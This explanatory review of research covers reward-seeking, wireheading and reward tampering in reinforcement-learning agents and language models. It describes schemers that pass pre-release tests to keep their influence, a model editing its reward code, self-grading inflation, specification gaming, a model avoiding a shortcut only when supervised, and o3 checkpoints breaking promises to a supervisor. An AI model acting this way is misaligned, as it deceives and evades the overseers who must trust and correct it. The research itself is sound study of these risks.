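### Several motives can fit the same training

In Alex Mallen's "behavioral selection model", from December 2025, the desire for reward is one of several possible results of training. A pattern of thought gains influence in this model if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Mallen's example is an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for high scores from a reward model, a second network that evaluates its work.

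An AI that wants reward will do well in this training. So will a "schemer", an AI that wants something later on, such as long-term power, and earns reward now to keep its influence until then. The raspberry-loving agent that collects blueberries has a similar strategy. An AI might also have a mixture of narrower drives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for getting high scores from the reward model, which together earn as much reward. The agent Turner describes is closest to this last type. If each of these AIs earned the maximum reward throughout training, developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had.

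A flawed reward puts the motives that developers intend at a disadvantage. If some of the tests used to reward a coding AI are wrong, an AI that cares only about correct code will score lower than one that also passes the wrong tests.

Mallen also considers an AI that wants a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. As long as the only way to raise that number is to write code that scores well, training favours this motive as much as a desire for the reward itself. If the AI later becomes able to edit the log file, it can get what it wants without writing any code. Training would then no longer favour this motive, because the edit doesn't change the reward that the training algorithm uses. But by then developers might have deployed an AI that looked reliable only because it couldn't tamper with the log.

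Which motive an AI ends up with also depends on what networks learn most easily. A single general motive may need less of the network than many separate ones, and it can guide the AI through unfamiliar tasks. Narrow drives need less reasoning, so they may be faster. Habits from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, also carry over. Mallen doesn't expect real AIs to reach the maximum reward, partly because many ways of cheating never come up in training. He acknowledges that his model will be of little use if early accidents have lasting effects, for instance if a few penalties stop an AI from ever trying a certain trick again.

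Developers also select among models when they test them before release. An AI that openly takes any reward offered would fail Mallen's honest test, and the developers could retrain it. A schemer has a reason to pass, so testing could remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers.

### What Turner changed his mind about

In December 2025, Turner responded to people who had asked whether the "reward hacking" of recent language models proved him wrong. He thinks it doesn't, because his earlier essay was about agents that seek the reward signal for its own sake, while nearly all the reported cases are specification gaming, such as writing expected test answers directly into a program. He adds that an AI that mentions reward in its written reasoning may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

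He does withdraw one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that a desire for reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't yet know what reward was at that stage. A robot that starts with an untrained network may indeed not know. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

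Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He also suspects that models learn from their training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then do the same because they see themselves as smart AIs. He has found it easier than expected to shape what language models want, so he thinks developers could probably make one prioritise reward if they tried, perhaps just by telling it to.

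He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and has set out what would count against him. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
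- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, and doesn't just find unintended ways to complete tasks.

A second prediction is that any such behaviour would come from stereotypes about AI. Refuting it would require both such a result and evidence that the stereotypes weren't the cause. Researchers could provide that evidence by reproducing the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, showing that it persists after they remove the stereotypes, or tracing it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone.

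These conditions make the dispute easier to settle, but they are hard to meet. An AI that wanted reward wouldn't meet them if it hid this from researchers or never had a realistic chance to tamper. Some readers also doubt that the distinction matters much in practice. One argues that an AI that pursues high scores by any means short of tampering behaves almost the same as one that wants the score itself, except in the rare case where it can overwrite the score.

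### Expectations for more capable models

If an agent mainly values something other than reward, Turner expects it to resist self-stimulation more strongly as it becomes more intelligent, because it will better understand how self-stimulation would change its values. Since 2025 he has put less weight on the assumption that these other values come first.

Gwern and Herd expect the opposite trend. Gwern thinks language models already optimise reward and that this causes their reward hacking. Herd expects developers to turn language models into agents with explicit goals before any general desire for reward becomes the main danger. He also thinks an AI would have to plan a lot before it could securely stimulate its own reward signal, and that its other motives, including any concern for people, would affect what it did while it planned.

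Byrnes argues that current language models get most of their abilities, and much of their good behaviour, from pretraining. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, he expects pretraining's influence to weaken and the incentive to misbehave undetected to grow. He expects a more capable AI to be better at detecting when it is unobserved, though he doesn't think it will necessarily want to seize a reward button.

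Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, sees early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. Others disagree about what those signs mean. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one contributor thinks models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, while another sees in a Claude model only an "overpowering urge" to appear successful. Mallen expects harder training to reduce the influence of pretraining and favour more general motives, which could be reward-seeking or scheming. He makes no firm prediction for the most advanced systems, because other AIs may by then be deliberately shaping those systems' motives.

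## Can a learner get stuck, and does capability free it?

A learner that improves its policy by small steps can get stuck in self-stimulation even when working would earn more reward. A more capable agent may well escape this trap. But better planning, a better model of the world and more exploration all lead a reward maximiser towards whatever earns the most reward. If that is self-stimulation, they can also lead an agent that is working to stop.

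### A trap in two steps

Suppose the cleaning robot takes only two actions per episode, and each time it either works or presses a button. Working twice finishes a job and earns 10 points. Pressing twice earns 6. Doing one of each earns nothing, because the robot neither finishes the job nor holds the button down long enough.

The robot can't remember its first action, so a single number describes its policy, the probability p that it works at any step. It works twice with probability p² and presses twice with probability (1 − p)², which gives an expected reward of

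10p² + 6(1 − p)².

The slope of this curve is 32p − 12. It is negative when p is below 0.375, so working slightly more often lowers the expected reward. A learner that starts at p = 0.3 and keeps moving in the direction of higher reward will work less and less, until it always presses and earns 6 points. A learner that starts at p = 0.4 ends up always working and earns 10.

Once the robot always presses, no small change in its behavior raises its expected reward. Working a tenth of the time would cut that reward from 6 to 4.96, and the reward would exceed 6 only if p jumped above 0.75. Always pressing is therefore a local optimum, while always working is the global optimum. A planner that knows the rewards compares the four possible sequences instead of following the slope. It finds that working twice earns the most, so it works, whatever it was doing before. On the escape reading, then,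 the claim is correct in this example.

If the rewards are swapped, so that pressing twice earns 10 and working twice earns 6, the slope becomes 32p − 20, and a learner that starts with p above 0.625 ends up always working. It never settles on pressing the button, even though that would earn more, whereas the planner starts pressing at once. A designer who wants a clean office would prefer the stuck learner. Turner's argument that training need not produce an agent that wants reward relies partly on this kind of limited exploration.

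### When a richer policy removes the trap

Whether a learner gets stuck also depends on what its policy can represent. If we restore the original rewards and give the robot a memory of its first action, it can learn one habit for after working and another for after pressing. It again starts with a 30% chance of working in every situation.

At first, the robot with a memory still becomes less likely to start with work, because that earns points only if it works again, which it seldom does. But whenever it does start with work, it learns to continue, since continuing earns 10 points and stopping earns none. If it uses softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities, and follows the exact slope in small steps, its chance of starting with work falls from 30% to about 25% and then rises towards 100%. The robot without a memory gets stuck from the same starting point.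 Neither robot plans ahead or explores more than the other, so the difference comes from the memory.

In larger tasks this kind of recovery can take far too long. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes tasks in which the learner's preference for the best action falls throughout a long first stage of training and stays below its preference for every other action. During that stage the learner would look stuck, even though it isn't trapped in a local optimum.

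Real learners must also estimate the slope from the actions they happen to try. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) examines how quickly different algorithms commit to an action once they start sampling it. The plain softmax method commits slowly enough that it almost surely reaches the best action eventually. Natural policy gradient and one other method can commit to a poor action so quickly that they never recover. An algorithm that updates more strongly on each trial can therefore be more likely to get stuck.

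### Perfect reasoning can also get stuck

The planner in the two-step game knew in advance what every sequence would earn. An agent that has to find this out may stick with a poor policy even if it reasons perfectly from its evidence.

The reason is the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and an odd enough language can make an odd hypothesis short. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer could follow, there is a prior that makes AIXI keep to that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small amount.

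Leike and Hutter construct this prior from a hypothesis in which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the given policy, but the first time it does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever. They call this outcome "hell" and the prior "dogmatic".

Suppose the robot taps its sensor and earns 0.3 per step, where the maximum is 1. It gives the hell hypothesis ten times as much weight as all ordinary hypotheses together. If it stopped tapping, it could expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per step, even if it assumed it would earn the maximum in any ordinary world. So it keeps tapping. More experience won't change this, because the hell hypothesis and the ordinary ones make the same predictions about what happens while it taps. If the prior were built around cleaning instead, the same robot would keep cleaning and never try the sensor.

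The resulting policy can be very bad. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may get only a third of them right, although guessing at random would get half.

Lengthening an agent's planning horizon can, unexpectedly, cause it to get stuck. An agent that counts only its next reward succeeds at the prediction task because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". At the other extreme, an agent whose horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally if it considers only a certain class of worlds in which it can recover from any mistake. Agents between these extremes look far enough ahead to take a possible permanent loss into account, but their horizon may be too short to justify testing whether the danger is real.

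Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these priors unnatural, so their theorem doesn't show that realistic agents are often this biased. It does show that intelligence, in the sense of drawing the right conclusions from evidence, is not enough to guarantee that a stuck learner gets free. AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but not necessarily of what it never tries.

Less extreme cases appear in ordinary simulations. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) put scaled-down versions of AIXI in mazes where certain tiles dispense reward with a fixed probability. In one large maze, the agent explored widely but settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

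They also compared two world models in a smaller maze. With the first, the agent took the layout as known and only had to find the dispenser. Once it did, it was certain there was nothing left to look for and stayed there. With the second, the agent was also unsure about the layout, the number of dispensers and how much reward they gave. It explored more, collected more reward and was less likely to get stuck, because its model allowed for a better dispenser elsewhere. Even so, both kinds of agent had largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

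A wider model helped these agents find ordinary sources of reward, but it can just as well include ways to tamper with the reward signal, such as the tile in the *AIXIjs* demonstration that modifies the agent's sensors.

### The danger of trying everything

More exploration might free a stuck learner, but Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee good performance includes taking actions that the agent itself expects to be very damaging or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are certain to approach the best performance possible from wherever they find themselves, in every environment a computer could simulate.

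Such an agent can never give up on any course of action for good. Suppose it has opened a door a thousand times and found nothing. In some possible world consistent with all its experience so far, opening the door once more brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that has to succeed in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it opens the door again. For the same reason, it keeps trying every other course of action for as long as it can.

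Some of these actions may be fatal. If one has a 5% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has only about a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and no chance of surviving forever. It can avoid being destroyed only if it loses the ability to take the fatal action, which Cohen and his co-authors call being incapacitated.

An agent that explores this much would also keep trying any form of self-stimulation within its reach, so its designers couldn't count on it never finding the button. The theorem's proof assumes that no course of action leads to almost maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Secure control over the reward signal would violate this assumption. An agent designed to recognise that it had such control could stop exploring, but the existing agents with this guarantee would keep trying everything even then.

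An agent like AIXI behaves more cautiously because it explores only when it expects to gain from doing so. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives any reward, or gives none until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1 and a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected discounted average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step, so it should explore.

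If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give any. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46 per step, so it sticks to the first action. If the second action begins to give reward at step 200, the agent will never find out. It has made no mistake, since further attempts weren't worth the expected loss. A very intelligent robot might likewise never test a doubtful button because its work brings enough reward, or might stay at a mediocre button because looking for something better seems too risky.

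Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In a simple simulated environment with lasting dangers, it outperformed both its mentor and several agents that explored for themselves. If the mentor never touches the sensor, the agent won't discover tampering through exploration. But Mentee still maximises reward when it acts alone, so it could tamper if its world model predicted that tampering would increase its reward.

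### A capped reward that still displaced the task

Under Metoyer's capped reward, an agent that only relieves its three needs earns at most 0.75 per episode, so the best policy resets them once or twice and then finishes the task. Metoyer tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find this policy.

The agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. In the first task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. In both tasks, the agent sees only the tiles near it. Seeing a new view relieves one need, picking something up relieves another, and opening a door relieves the third. The reset is one of seven actions and, in the main experiments, carries no penalty.

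Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of recent episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
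| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. The satisfaction signal helped when the agents couldn't trigger it themselves. With rescaling on, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding the slowly growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, but only 1 of 20 succeeded when the agent could also reset those needs.

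When Metoyer replayed the DoorKey policies on 200 layouts, they earned a discounted return of about 0.7, close to the most an agent can earn without finishing the task. A good solution would have earned at least 1.46 on every layout, so these agents weren't following a clever plan to get more reward.

The trained agents acted nearly at random, so they hadn't settled into constantly pressing the reset button either. The entropy of their choices, a measure of unpredictability, was 1.84 to 1.94, compared with 1.95 for completely random choice among seven actions. A random agent would press the reset button on about 14% of its steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when those needs grew fast. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

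The agents reached the goal by chance at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, typically within the first 30,000 steps, so they had not simply failed to discover it. They still failed to solve the task in 77 of those runs. In just seven of the 77, they had partly learned to reach the goal before their performance declined.

Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already gets almost all of the available relief, because it presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. Training then mostly teaches the agent when to press, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation.

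The result is therefore a failure to learn, but it has not been shown to be a local optimum. That would require showing that every small change to the policy lowers its return, which seems unlikely for a nearly random agent, since it would presumably earn more by walking to the goal a little more often. In the two-step game the slope of the return points the wrong way, but in Metoyer's experiment it may point the right way and be too small for the learner to follow.

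In DoorKey, with slowly growing needs and rescaling on, Metoyer solved the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward each time the learner pressed the reset.

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that pressed at random would lose about 9 points in a full episode, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from relief. Metoyer had expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed with this penalty, but all 20 did. The agents still learned more slowly than agents without a reset action, and in seven runs they pressed at least once per episode on average. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so changing the reward was enough to free the agents without making them more capable.

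Metoyer's agents sometimes failed in another way, even without the reset. When their needs grew quickly, many kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At the fastest growth rate, agents with this habit had an average discounted return of about −0.94, while a good solution returned at least 0.97 on every layout Metoyer checked. Metoyer expected agents to avoid the habit if they found the goal first, and so started some of them in the goal room early in training. Ten of 20 runs still ended in the habit, compared with nine of 20 without this help.

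Metoyer tested one learning algorithm on two small tasks and didn't vary the size of the network or the strength of the built-in incentive to explore, so the experiments can't show whether a more capable learner would have succeeded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence from language models. In small grid games, larger models and several aids to exploration mostly failed to free agents from locally rewarding loops.

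### Curiosity and the noisy television

Designers often encourage exploration by adding a reward for curiosity, but an agent can learn to stimulate that reward too. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what would happen next. An agent usually predicts badly in unfamiliar places, so this reward leads it to new ones. Even with no reward from the game itself, one version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games tested.

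Burda and colleagues then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent couldn't predict what would appear next, so it could reward itself by changing channels instead of exploring the maze. The television slowed learning drastically, although after long training agents sometimes still found the real reward at the end of the maze.

For an agent that maximizes only this curiosity reward, watching the television may be the global optimum, because the television stays unpredictable while the corridors become predictable after a few visits. If so, better planning would only take the agent to the television sooner, and designers would have to change the reward to prevent this.

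*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several attempts to keep curious agents from getting stuck on noise. An early one rewarded the agent for improving its predictions, so pure noise soon stopped earning it reward. Another used only features of the world that the agent could influence, but it failed when the agent held the TV's remote control. Counting how often the agent has visited each state reliably avoided the problem in small mazes, but it is impractical where the agent rarely sees the same state twice.

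Knowledge-seeking agents that measure how much their beliefs change also ignore pure noise. In one maze tested by Aslanides and colleagues, such an agent walked past the reward dispenser and explored more than 90% of the maze within 440 steps.

### Snakes and a tempting fruit

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, modelled wireheading as a kind of addiction. They modified the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. On a grid of 64 squares, a healthy seed earned 20 points and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" fruit immediately earned more points but made the snake grow much faster, using up space it needed for later meals.

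The experiment compared three settings, with 20 agents trained in each. In the first, the drug had no effect. In the second, it earned 30 points and lengthened the snake by four squares, and in the third it earned 120 points and lengthened the snake by eight. The snake starts four squares long and has 60 squares to grow into. Filling them would earn 1,200 points with seeds alone, but only 450 with the weaker drug and about 900 with the stronger one.

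The agents without an active drug scored clearly higher in training and in later tests. The others settled at stable but lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been stuck in local optima, and that better exploration could free them.

The short planning horizon may explain part of the result. The agents learned with γ = 0.9, which gives little weight to rewards more than about ten steps away. If a snake finds a seed every six steps, all its future seeds together are worth only about 23 points to it. The stronger drug immediately earns 100 points more than a seed, so with this discounting it would be worth eating even if the snake died straight afterwards. A longer horizon might therefore help more than extra exploration. The comparison is also imperfect because the active drug makes the game harder. A snake that eats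 it by accident grows suddenly and has less room to turn.

The drug is also part of the game's reward rule, so eating it is closer to specification gaming than to tampering. The experiment is still a reasonable model of the escape reading, since the drug yields less reward in the long run than the seeds. But Behzadan and colleagues chose the numbers to make that true. If the drug had lengthened the snake no more than a seed did, a perfect player would have eaten the drug whenever it could.

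### Which abilities help, and what do they lead to?

Random exploration is often too weak to free a learner by itself. Suppose the robot in the original two-step game always presses, except that it takes a random action 10% of the time. It then works by accident on 5% of its steps. It works on both steps in only one episode in 400. In nearly one episode in ten, it works on one step and presses on the other, which earns nothing. Most of its accidents are therefore evidence against working. If the job took ten steps in a row, the robot would finish it by accident about once in ten trillion episodes. To escape, it would have to commit to an unfamiliar course of action for long enough to see the result and then, as Metoyer's agents show, learn from it.

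Search makes it easier to get unstuck because an agent can compare whole sequences of actions without carrying them out. A planner can predict whether a period of low reward would lead to something better. But it can compare only the sequences that its model covers, and if the model is wrong, it may choose the wrong sequence with high confidence.

A better model can therefore change what the agent ends up doing. The two-step game could include a third action that rewrites the robot's reward counter. Rewriting twice earns 12 points, and mixing it with any other action earns nothing. A planner that doesn't know about this action will stop pressing the button and work for 10 points. If it then learns how the counter operates, it will stop working and rewrite the counter. The first improvement seems to end self-stimulation, but the second brings it back in a more efficient form.

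Good behaviour that depends on a local optimum is therefore fragile. A robot may clean reliably for years because it learns by small steps and has never had a reason to touch its sensor. If its makers then add a model that includes the sensor and a planner that scores actions by expected reward, the robot may start tampering the first time it makes a plan. A planner that scores actions by how clean the floor will be would choose work in every version of the game.

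## What do language models do when they can influence their reward?

Unlike the agents in the mazes and grids of the previous section, a language model is trained on text that discusses reward before its reinforcement learning begins. It can reason in writing about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and sometimes reasons about how to score well. In experiments, language models often engage in specification gaming, and there is growing evidence of reward-seeking, behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Self-stimulation is much rarer, and the clearest case comes from an experiment that made it very easy.

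### An early test of reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) looked for reward tampering in a version of Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic. They trained it on a series of tasks that let it earn undeserved reward, starting with mild cases such as agreeing with a user's political views and moving on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model a task it hadn't been trained on, with access to the code that calculated its reward, to see whether learning to game the easier tasks would lead it to tamper with that code.

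The model edited its reward function 8 times in about 33,000 trials, by Turner's count. He takes this as support for his view that training with reward doesn't make a model want reward, since the model nearly always left an obviously faulty reward function alone. The few edits were real reward tampering, and they occurred on a task that the model had never trained on. But the low count is weak evidence about more capable models, because a model that leaves its reward function alone may not want reward or may not notice the opportunity.

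### Grading its own work

Africa and Ting gave models direct control of their reward. They first prove that manipulating the reward is the best policy at every discount factor if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always take an action that brings a reward of 1, and working on the task brings an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. As in the general argument for self-stimulation, working is then worse than manipulating the reward, since each step of work gives up at least 1 − r in expected reward, or 0.2 if r is 0.8.

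In the experiment, a model did a task and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

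When Llama's own grades set its reward, it learned to give its summaries nearly full marks. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when its reward came from outside and it didn't grade itself. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. Control of the reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence.

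Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that judged 80% of reviews correctly and always gave itself full marks would have an inflation of exactly 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

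This is self-stimulation, since the models produced their own reward directly, but it is weak evidence that they wanted reward. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, the training algorithm made high grades more likely, as it would with any output that led to reward. The model could learn to inflate its grades without knowing what they were for. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that a model more aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

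### Gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that researchers designed in 2017 to expose safety problems. In some of the games, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the models the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal.

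In one game, the agent should water tomato plants, but its reward depends on how the plants look, and it can tamper with the game to make them all look watered. Without any training on the game, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which suggests that it sometimes benefited from the false appearance. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model, scored 5.0 on both measures. The highest possible observed reward is roughly 55, while the highest hidden score is about 15, so a reward maximiser that understood the game would have tampered much more than either model did.

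Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on four other games, but trained none on the tomato game. The models learned specification gaming in the two games that have a separate hidden score. One is a simplified boat race in which the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. The two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 this way, with a hidden score near zero.

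Çağatan and Zhao describe this as settling on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering a better one. Their figures suggest that the better strategy may not have produced much more reward. An untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did complete laps and got a hidden score of 48, but its observed reward was only about 24. If the episodes were equally long, the trained models would have gained little by racing properly, and the main problem was the reward.

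In another game, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The model with 7 billion weights reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of its three runs. The model with 14 billion weights reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Since 40 is roughly the highest observed reward possible, the larger model had probably learned to avoid the shortcut under supervision and take it otherwise. It behaved better overall than the smaller model, but seems to have done so by detecting more accurately whether a supervisor was present. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop this run before training had fully settled.

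Training on the reward produced the gap between observed reward and hidden score, since the models showed no such gap before training. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it, and neither a longer record of past steps nor more precise credit for individual steps helped. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to the models' initial competence, which leads them straight to the nearest reward, so they never try the alternatives. Metoyer's agents failed differently, still acting almost at random after training.

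Longer reasoning and clearer instructions helped models that hadn't trained on the games, but didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-5-mini also looped in the boat race, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Its hidden score rose from about 13 to 21 when it reasoned for longer. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, which was less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score without that instruction.

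### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These scores can't show whether a model wants to please its grader or help its users, since both motives can earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation.

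Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They count as graders the process that scores a model in training, one that scores it in a test, and a monitor that watches it in use. Reward-seeking under this definition is broader than a desire for the reward signal, and a model can be a strong reward-seeker without tampering with anything.

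Their simplest test concerns programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how an AI behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then write code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

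grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

Here G is the grader, D is the other party, f is the feature, and the rate is how often the copy's code has it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

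The method needs a second party with the opposite preference because a model may otherwise assume that everyone agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Its training, rather than the method, may explain this, because the original model already had this tendency and this version had learned its role least thoroughly.

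### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. Before the test, some copies learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

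| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. It already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. The opposite belief made the model keep its word. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern, with a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

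The tests of programming style also support an upward trend. At each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and every other party grew in the grader's favour over the training run. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

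The rise was clear on short Python tasks and the promise test, but smaller and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but the models may have been less interested in the grader on those tasks or may just have recalled the documents less often.

All this evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. For these reasons, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might reason closely about its grader on a programming exercise that resembles its training, but hardly at all in an ordinary conversation.

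### Models that recognise the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which was to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. They chose this example for its clarity, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

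In tests of this kind, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one didn't favour it consistently more than the early one. Across tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The upward trend is therefore much clearer when the belief comes from training documents than when it comes from the prompt.

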